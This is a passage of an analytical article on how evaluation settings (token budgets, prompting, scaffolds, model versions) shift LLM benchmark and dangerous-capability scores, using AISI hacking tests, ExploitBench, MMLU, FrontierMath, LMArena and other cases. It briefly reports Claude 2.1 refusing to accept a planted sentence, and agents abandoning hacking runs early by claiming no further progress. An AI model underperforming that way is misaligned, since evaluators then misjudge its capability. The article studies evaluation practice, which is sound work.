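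A fixed cap can also make progress look slower. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applied to the earlier estimate, that would mean a doubling roughly every 2.9 months, although the two AISI figures cover different periods. The newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the same small cap limits them more than it limits older models.

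### Where more tokens helped

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published in June 2026 by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, examines whether this happens outside hacking. The team tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier data from two hacking benchmarks. The combined data covers 12 models, only two of which were tested on all seven benchmarks.

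The model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the software told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. In the other, the software replied only that it had saved the answer. Both conditions allowed up to 999 answers per attempt, but an attempt ended early if a second model judged that three answers in a row meant the same thing.

The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the highest commonly used limit to the study's limit, with both conditions combined. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

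| Benchmark | Usual limit | Study's limit | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
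| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues say models have little left to gain on either software benchmark. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench was small because the budget there rose by only 37%. Per doubling of the budget, TerminalBench scores improved nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

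On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving at 100 million. The oldest and the newest had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. The oldest had stopped making progress, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the 32 steps.

One objection to these results is that, in ordinary use, nobody tells a model whether its answer is right. This feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where a larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. It made almost no difference on FrontierMath, where the gains were 11.9 and 11.4 points. But even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A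 model that replaces a right answer with a wrong one has the knowledge, but someone who relies on its final answer does not benefit.

Many failed runs never reached the token limit. When the model received feedback, 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench ended because they ran out of tokens, compared with 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving nearly the same answer. A higher token limit would not have changed those runs, but a different prompt or a less strict rule about repetition might have.

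HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A model giving medical advice cannot test its answers this way.

The benchmark may also be partly responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes HealthBench as approaching a noise ceiling, beyond which differences in score no longer reflect differences in quality. On HealthBench Hard, the version that McFadyen and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 34.7 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.1. On HealthBench Professional, a newer, separate test of clinical work, the score rose from 46.2 to 60.5. If HealthBench Hard can't detect the improvement between those two models, it might not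 detect an improvement from longer reasoning either.

### Estimating when a model crosses a threshold

Developers and regulators often require extra safeguards once a model's dangerous abilities pass a set level, called a capability threshold. AISI illustrates how the token budget could determine whether a model is judged to have passed it, using a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million.

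Going from 2 million to 50 million multiplies the budget by 25, which is log₂ 25, or about 4.64 doublings. If success rises by the same amount with each doubling, as it roughly did in AISI's tests, each one adds 25/4.64, or about 5.4 points. With b in millions of tokens, the success rate is then:

success = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(b/2)

Suppose the threshold is 20%. To reach it, the model needs 15 more points than it scored at 2 million tokens. That takes about 2.8 doublings (15/5.4), or a budget of nearly 14 million tokens. A developer who tested with 10 million tokens would report about 17.5% and conclude that the model was below the threshold, while one who tested the same model with 20 million would report about 23% and have to add safeguards.

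The calculation is sensitive to the first measurement. If the true success rate at 2 million tokens were 10% instead of 5%, the line would cross 20% at 10 million. With 100 attempts, a measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 points, so an error of 5 points would be unusual but not extraordinary. Hard tasks often get far fewer attempts.

The straight line is the larger assumption. It can't hold everywhere, since it reaches zero at about 1 million tokens and would eventually pass 100%. It is a reasonable guess between two measured points, but an evaluator who wants to save money would measure at 2 million and 4 million tokens and extend the line upwards. This assumes that the model will keep improving at the same rate, that its scaffold will still work well after hundreds more turns, and that the remaining tasks are of the same kind. Extending the line can badly overestimate results,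 as HealthBench shows. It can also underestimate them, because a long task such as The Last Ones could stay at zero through several doublings and then become solvable. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but lists whether this is possible as an open question.

The average also doesn't show whether an attacker with 50 million tokens would do better with one long attempt or many short ones. If every task has a 5% chance of success with 2 million tokens, 25 short attempts would solve a given task 72% of the time, far better than the 30% from one long attempt. But if the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others at that budget, 25 short attempts still solve only 5%. The late successes in AISI's tests suggest that some tasks need one long run. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into ten runs, and counting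 a task as solved if any run succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61% but added less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

### The case for publishing curves

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a June 2026 essay and in a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference that developers should publish a model's performance across a range of computation budgets rather than a single score. He writes in the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single scores obscure trends in capability and safety. He also proposes that developers revise their safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of computation.

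Brown's example was his own company's launch table for GPT-5.5, which in his account hid the model's gain over GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave each model one score per benchmark. On CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and GPT-5.4 79.0%. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools, the scores were 55.6% and 54.6%. The largest gain on a public agent benchmark was on Terminal-Bench, from 75.1% to 82.7%. Someone who compared the two columns would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was a modest update.

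When the curve of score against computation is nearly flat, a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in computation. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of the token budget adds 1.4 points to GPT-5.4's score around 80% on CyberGym. GPT-5.4 would then need four times as many tokens to match GPT-5.5. The table also doesn't show whether the gap would widen if both models had more tokens, as AISI found when it compared newer models with older ones. Plotting each model's score against its token budget would answer both questions, but only OpenAI's own runs could show how large the difference in computation actually was.

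Brown's employer, OpenAI, benefits from this argument. It has emphasised how much its models can do with few tokens, and a chart with tokens along the bottom shows that strength. A chart with cost or time along the bottom might put the models in a different order, because a cheap model can write more for the same money and a fast one can write more in the same time. This is a reason to publish more than one kind of curve, but it doesn't weaken the case against reporting a single number.

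In July 2026, OpenAI adopted part of the proposal. The system card for GPT-5.6 shows scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. Varying effort differs from varying a cap because a low setting leads the model to think briefly, while a cap stops the model in the middle of its work if it reaches the limit. OpenAI adds that its results are a lower bound and that longer runs, among other changes, could reveal more capability.

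### Did GPT-5.6 Sol's curve stop early?

If ability depends on the budget, a developer could in principle choose a budget that keeps a model below a threshold. Shortly after OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, users on social media suggested that OpenAI had done something similar with Sol's results on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. The newsletter article *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* made this case using OpenAI's chart of the results. GPT-5.5's score began to level off soon after 100,000 output tokens (the tokens a model writes). Sol's score still seemed to be climbing steeply where its curve ended, just below the line for Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the article's view, a larger budget would have brought Sol level with Mythos 5 or above it.

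One possible motive is that a less alarming chart might have helped OpenAI release Sol more widely. The US government had recently restricted another Anthropic model, Fable 5, over concerns about cybersecurity, and had asked OpenAI to limit Sol at first to a small group of partners. The same article includes the caveat "I don't know whether this is true or not" and allows that there may be more ordinary reasons. It also quotes Brown's essay, in which he asked "at what inference budget should safety evaluations be run?"

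OpenAI's documents don't give a token budget for the chart. A footnote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) states that every model had five attempts in the benchmark's standard software and kept its reasoning from one turn to the next. The system card repeats this and mentions no limit on tokens or turns. It does give time limits of two hours and six hours for a similar benchmark, ExploitGym.

The benchmark's own rules probably explain where Sol's curve ended. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks, and it stops each run after 300 turns. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because a cost limit penalises models with high prices, and a time limit penalises models whose provider happens to be slow that day. On ExploitGym, the same two-hour limit had allowed some models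 about eight times as many turns as others. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also called 300 turns the standard setting. If OpenAI used that setting in June, Sol's curve would have ended at the highest reasoning effort it tested, within a limit that Lee and Brumley had published in May.

For the August post, OpenAI also ran the benchmark with 600 turns. With 300 turns, Sol had done better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. The gap narrowed with 600, so GPT-5.6-Cyber gained more from the extra turns than Sol did. One would not expect this if the standard limit had hidden an unusual amount of Sol's ability, though Sol may still have improved.

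The chart also had no formal role in OpenAI's decision about safeguards, since OpenAI lists ExploitBench as informational, with no threshold attached. OpenAI had already placed Sol in its High category for cybersecurity. To rule out the next category, Critical, it relied partly on research runs lasting several days that searched for new flaws in widely used software. It describes the computation for those runs as high but gives no figure, so outsiders can't judge whether it was enough.

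OpenAI also advertised Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third of the output tokens. In September, it announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol, and that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. A company determined to stay below that threshold would probably not have announced this three months later, unless the political risk had passed by then.

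The ordinary explanation is therefore more likely than a deliberate choice to make Sol look harmless. But readers had to work this out from documents that came before and after the chart. OpenAI could have settled the question in June by printing the turn limit under the chart.

### Who would pay for a long run

Large token budgets make testing more expensive, and the cost rises faster than the benefit. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each further gain takes as many additional tokens as the entire previous budget. In AISI's hypothetical example, raising the success rate from 30% to about 35% would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

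So far, a government or a large developer can afford these tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking exercises in the later AISI study would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on easy tasks and almost $100 on some of the hardest. ExploitBench can cost much more. According to the news site gentic.news, a full test cost $36,428 for Mythos Preview, or about $300 per run, and $3,075 for GPT-5.5, or $25 per run. An academic group would struggle to pay for a comparison of ten expensive models.

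Some critics also doubt that many attackers would spend so much. Ten dollars for one run would deter almost nobody, but most attempts at a hard task fail, so the cost of a single run is the wrong measure. Irregular proposes cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

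The lowest point of that curve is a sensible budget for estimating what a cost-conscious attacker would do. It is too low for simulating a government or a rich criminal group, which might pay far more per success to get into one particular network. The low end of the capability curve also matters because it indicates what people with little money could do. As the price of tokens falls, many others will be able to afford a budget that only a rich group can afford today, so a developer that plans to keep a model on sale for a year or more should test beyond today's cheapest budget.

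The objection about feedback is weaker for hacking tasks than for exam questions. AISI's software notified the models when they had completed a task, but a real attacker can usually tell too, for example by trying a stolen password. Such feedback is less realistic when the result takes weeks to appear, as in a biology experiment, or when a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

To avoid paying for tokens that add nothing, AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget. It would raise the limit until the model stopped solving new tasks, and treat the result as a sign of what the model can do. But a model can also stop solving new tasks because it gives up. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested two open models on ExploitBench and found that most runs ended with much of the budget unspent, because the model declared that it had finished or could make no further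 progress. Raising the limit alone would not have changed where most of those runs ended, but when the software told the models to continue, they made further progress, with smaller gains as the runs went on.

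## Comparisons between models tested in different ways

Changing the prompt, scaffold or token budget rarely helps two models equally. If testers use different settings for each model, the ranking can therefore be wrong even when every number in it is accurate.

Suppose model A scores S(A, e₁) with settings e₁, and model B scores S(B, e₂) with settings e₂. The gap between the published scores is a sum:

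S(A, e₁) − S(B, e₂) = [S(A, e₁) − S(B, e₁)] + [S(B, e₁) − S(B, e₂)]

When models A and B are tested under different settings, A's lead over B is the difference between their scores under A's settings plus what B would have gained from A's settings. If B would have gained a lot, A can score higher than B even if A is the weaker model.

A comparison of models A and B is fair if it meets either of two standards. Under the same-settings standard, testers give both models identical prompts, tools and budgets, so none of the gap in scores comes from testing B under different settings from A. Under the equal-effort standard, testers work as hard to get the best score from B as from A, then compare those best scores.

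Identical settings are easy to apply and check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, every model gets the same prompt and Python tool, and has to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. But identical settings can favour one model. Solved examples in the prompt had helped GPT-4 with medical exam questions, yet *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that they lowered the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A tester who gave both models the same five examples would give GPT-4 an advantage.

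Putting equal effort into each model avoids this problem, but testers have to decide how to measure effort, such as by hours of work, prompts tried or money spent on computation. Even with equal effort, a developer knows its own model better than a rival's. Testers also need fresh questions for the final score, because the winner's curse favours whichever model had more prompts tried.

The right way to compare models depends on the decision the comparison will inform. A company that plans to put a new model into an existing product without rewriting the product's prompts should compare models using those prompts. Someone who wants to know which of two models could do more harm should test each with the prompts and settings that get the strongest performance from it.

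### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Google launched Gemini in December 2023 with the claim that its largest version, Ultra, was the first model to match human experts on the exam benchmark MMLU. On its product page, Google put Ultra's 90.0% next to GPT-4's 86.4% and the human experts' 89.8%. A footnote on the page acknowledged that the prompting techniques differed. The technical report, *Gemini*, contains all four scores needed for a fair comparison:

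| Model | Five solved examples | 32 chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% |

At launch, Google compared Ultra's score with 32 chains of thought to GPT-4's score with five examples, which gave Ultra a lead of 3.6 points. Ultra's lead shrinks to 2.8 points when both models use 32 chains of thought, and GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points when both use five examples.

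The model a tester would pick depends on the method. GPT-4 scored higher when both models got the customary five-example prompt, but Ultra scored higher when both methods were tried on both models and each model's best score was kept. The claim about human experts also depended on the method, because Ultra scored six points below them with five examples.

Under Google's method, Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, the software took the most common answer. Otherwise, it used the answer Ultra gave without any reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using separate validation questions. In an appendix to *Gemini*, Ultra scores 84.0% when it answers directly, 85.0% with a plain vote over 32 chains and 90.0% with Google's rule, so the rule accounts for five of the six points gained. With the same rule, GPT-4 rose by three points, from 84.2%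 to 87.3%. Google had devised the rule while working on Gemini, and it is hard to know whether a team working on GPT-4 would have chosen the same one.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, soon made such an effort. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) had already introduced Microsoft's Medprompt method for medical exams. For each question, Medprompt looks up similar solved questions and puts them in the prompt as examples, along with reasoning that GPT-4 itself had written. It then asks the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and combines the answers.

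Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 reached 89.1% on MMLU with five such calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Microsoft then extended the method by adding simpler prompts and using GPT-4's confidence in each answer to choose between them. This version scored 90.10% with 31 calls.

Gemini Ultra's 3.6-point lead over GPT-4, which Google had headlined, had become a deficit of 0.06 points. That deficit is roughly eight answers on a test of about 14,000 questions, far too few to show that GPT-4 was the better model. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* concluded that the two models were on a par, which seems right.

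Microsoft's comparison wasn't fair either. Google had not yet released Ultra, so Microsoft couldn't try Medprompt on it. The extended method also needed confidence scores that OpenAI's public API did not provide at the time.

The version of GPT-4 may have changed too. Microsoft labels its model GPT-4-1106, the November 2023 version, but its chart shows the same five-example score, 86.4%, that OpenAI had published for GPT-4. If Microsoft carried over the old figure, some of the improvement may come from the newer model. The same doubt applies to MATH, a set of competition problems. Google measured 52.9% for GPT-4 with four examples, while Microsoft reported 68.4% with none. Microsoft published no run with Google's prompt, so we can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the version.

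### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and got 10%, as *Nobody's Perfect* reported. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) presented this as o3 doing worse than OpenAI had stated.

OpenAI had disclosed part of the reason in December. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's Mark Chen had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute". The published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's later result. A careful reader could have expected a score near 10%, but people remembered the 25%.

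Epoch AI offered three possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or different problems, since its set had 180 and Epoch AI's had 290. If the larger set includes all the earlier problems, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, and a model that still solved those 45 would score at least 15.5% (45/290) on the larger set, even if it failed every added problem. Epoch AI's score was 10%, so at least five of the 15 points must have come from the model, the scaffold or the computation. If the added problems were no harder than the old ones, all 15 points came from those three sources.

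OpenAI's explanation was that it had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use. The non-profit ARC Prize could check this because it had tested both models on its visual puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December model, o3-preview, scored 76% with low computation and 88% with high, while the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that these were different models and that the released one had less computation available.

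Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that, in December, the high setting used about 172 times as much computation as the low one, which cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each.

The explanation is therefore sound, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The released o3 often failed to return an answer on its highest setting. It answered 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize refused to rank that result because the model tended to finish easy puzzles first. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model on it directly. This difference in training may explain some of the drop in puzzle scores.

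FrontierMath had a related weakness. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had the solutions to all but 50. Access to the solutions is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them. Comparing o3-preview's scores on the 50 withheld problems and the other 250 would have been a reasonable but coarse check, because a model with a true score of 25% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on 50 problems.

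### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", a phrase recorded by Willison. The downloadable version was a different model. It ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The article also cautioned that differences in score are often marginal.

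Meta replied, accurately, that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for conversation. In the more than 2,000 votes that LMArena published, the experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and emoticons. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But Meta advertised the score as part of Maverick's "performance to cost ratio", and a buyer would naturally have taken it to describe the model on offer. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and changed its own policy.

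Nobody seems to have tested how much of the difference came from style alone. A tester could have asked the downloadable Maverick to write in the same chatty style and had people vote on its answers. If its score had risen close to 1417, the gap would have come mostly from elicitation. If not, Meta's extra training had added something that a prompt couldn't.

Meta had also tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the month before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta. The researchers also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise.

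With noise of that size, the highest scorer among 27 identical models would land about 22 points above its true score on average, which would imply that it wins 53% of votes against a model that is actually its equal. Real differences between variants would add to this gain. Singh and colleagues' simulations give inconsistent estimates of the total benefit. One passage puts it at about 100 points from ten variants, and another at about 50 points from twenty. Arena's *Our Response* disputes the larger figure.

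LMArena defended itself by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. New votes after the release would remove the effect of luck, but the company would still benefit from having chosen the variant that voters like best, which was Willison's objection. In Maverick's case, the published score was not for the released model.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The public versions of o3 and Maverick were weaker than the versions that produced their launch scores. The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview began with a test of a weaker version than customers received.

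Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic expected a rival to need six to 18 months to catch up, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Within weeks, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the two models performed almost equally well. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert hacking exercises and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

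Axios inferred that defenders were losing their head start. On 13 May, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available.

That same day, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5 in the same report. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

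Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to these two versions. The early one was an internal checkpoint, a snapshot of the model saved during development. The stronger one was the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. AISI's first comparison used fair settings, and people who called it a tie were right about the early version, which was the one AISI tested. But the organisations using "Mythos Preview" had the stronger version under the same name.

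Scores on many of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum. Even under AISI's usual token cap, the Mythos model solved all six of the longest hacking tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 fell short on only one. Such a test can't show which model is better, even if the difference is large. The maximum may also be well below 100%. In ExploitGym, models must produce working attacks on 898 known flaws, but its developers estimate that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of them, so a perfect model would score about 65%.

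To get around this, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

The index is more persuasive than any single result. Two models with the same true success rate on The Last Ones could still split at least as unevenly as six to three in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI's figure for the early Mythos on expert exercises fell from 73% in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* to 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5, a bigger change than the gap between the two models.

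The evidence above concerns exploiting known weaknesses. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering new ones much less clear, so the title of Schneier's post may hold up better than the general claim of a tie. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, after Anthropic's partners began using Mythos. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

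### Motive, habit and convenience

High scores help companies sell a model. On tests of dangerous abilities, companies can benefit from low scores, because a high score may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. If these incentives decided the settings, companies would choose settings that raise scores as much as possible on marketing benchmarks, and would test for danger with weak prompts and small budgets.

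A developer can have incentives both to overstate and to understate a model's hacking ability. A strong hacking score also attracts customers who defend networks, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities.

Many of the same choices also have ordinary explanations. MMLU prompts usually included five examples, and copying a rival's published score takes little effort. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 gave one score per benchmark, as is common, and GPT-5.6 Sol's curve probably ended where it did because of a standard turn limit.

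Google had measured GPT-4 with 32 chains of thought in November 2023 and printed the result in its report, yet it put the older 86.4% in the headline. Convenience is a poor explanation, since Google already had the fair number. The choice looks like a marketing decision, though Google hardly concealed it. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account fits what LMArena found.

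The direction of a company's mistakes can also help show whether motive played a part. If eight unrelated choices had nothing to do with motive, all eight would favour the company only once in 256 times. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 offers a small test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) documented several scores that OpenAI changed after first publishing them. OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. It lowered the mathematics score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and later raised it to 83%. But OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a medical benchmark, and it doubled its own older model's score on a hacking test, which made Astra's improvement look smaller.

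This mixed pattern suggests haste at least as much as deliberate choice. OpenAI attributed the changes to corrections and ordinary noise. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that rerunning tests under new conditions is quick and good for marketing, and both explanations could be true.

Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one. The lower score was still higher than that of any other publicly released model, so in this case Astra ranked first even in a fairer comparison, though by a much smaller margin.

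The most direct evidence that a company chose settings for their results would come from comparing how it tests the same model for marketing and for danger. If it allowed 50 attempts, a tuned scaffold and maximum reasoning on a coding benchmark, but one attempt with default settings on a hacking test, habit would be a weak excuse, since its staff clearly knew how to test more thoroughly. Separate teams might still produce that difference by accident, and at OpenAI different teams run different tests. Dated test plans would help rule out a deliberate choice if they showed that the company fixed its settings before seeing any scores.

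## Independent tests that used the wrong settings

Outside testers usually have less to gain from a particular score than the developer does, but they also know less about how the developer trained the model. Outsiders have reported several well-known low scores that the developer or another outsider later traced to problems with the test.

### Claude 2.1 and the out-of-place sentence

In late 2023, Anthropic released Claude 2.1, which could take in 200,000 tokens (about 150,000 words) at once. Greg Kamradt gave it a recall test that he had already run on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. He filled the prompt with essays by Paul Graham, placed a statement somewhere among them, asked the model to retrieve it and had GPT-4 mark the answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*, Claude nearly always found statements at the very beginning or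 end. Elsewhere, its accuracy began to slip when prompts reached about 24,000 tokens and fell sharply above 90,000. GPT-4 Turbo had done better. The article called retrieval from such long prompts "basically useless" wherever reliability matters.

There was little evidence for such a strong verdict. The slides *LLM Context Length Testing* describe the GPT-4 version of the test, which covered 15 positions and 15 document lengths and repeated only the tests on longer documents, so each point on the chart was based on one or two answers.

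On 6 December, Willison (2023) reported Anthropic's response in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. Anthropic had started Claude's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let the model continue. This raised the score from 27% to 98% on Anthropic's own version of the test.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*, Anthropic's explanation was that it had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer when a document gave too little support. In one example, researchers hid a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" in a legal text, and Claude would not accept that the holiday existed. The test had therefore measured both whether Claude could find a stray sentence and whether it was willing to rely on one.

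The added words reveal nothing about the answer except that a single sentence contains it, so most of the 71-point gain must reflect an ability Claude already had. A user looking for one fact could add the same words, but they wouldn't suit a request for a summary. They may also weaken a caution that Anthropic had deliberately trained into the model. A fuller retest would count how often Claude invents an answer when the document doesn't contain one. The Decoder also doubted that the added words would help outside the tested scenario, and noted that their effect on GPT-4 Turbo was still unknown. The correction therefore didn't settle which of the two models had better recall.

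### LLaMA's score on a public leaderboard

The company Hugging Face runs a leaderboard for models that anyone can download. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there on the exam benchmark MMLU than in Meta's paper. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that Meta had mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them. Others reproduced Meta's score with HELM, a set of testing programs from Stanford.

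Hugging Face compared three programs for running MMLU. All three put five solved examples in the prompt, a layout that testers had used since GPT-3, but they chose the model's answer differently:

- The original program, from the benchmark's creators, compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D.
- HELM requires the model to write the correct letter itself.
- The leaderboard's program, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of a letter and its text.

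The leaderboard's prompt also left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices". Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the scores, four of which are:

| Model | Original | HELM | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

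LLaMA 65B scored 4 points below Falcon 40B on the leaderboard but 8 points above it when tested with the original program, which Meta's team had adapted for its paper. Volunteers changed EleutherAI's program to match the original, and Hugging Face began retesting every model.

This correction was fair to LLaMA's rivals because it applied the same new method to all of them. Hugging Face worried that comparing only the four answer letters might help weak models too much, because it rules out irrelevant replies. The table shows little sign of this. GPT-NeoX scored less than a point higher than under HELM's stricter method, and Falcon 7B scored two points lower.

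The correction removed a 15-point error for LLaMA 65B, but it lowered the scores of the two weak models, GPT-NeoX and Falcon 7B, by seven to ten points. Guessing gives 25%, so the weak models seem to have learned some answers without being able to match them to letters. No single method gave every model its highest score.

Stanford CRFM's own later retest, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), had a similar problem. The testers meant to use the same prompts for all the major models but made an exception for Claude.

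### gpt-oss on other companies' computers

In August 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone could download and run. The company had trained them on a message format called Harmony, which labels the sender of each message and separates reasoning, tool calls and final answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes correct use of the format as critical to the models' best performance. Instructions at the start of the prompt also set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

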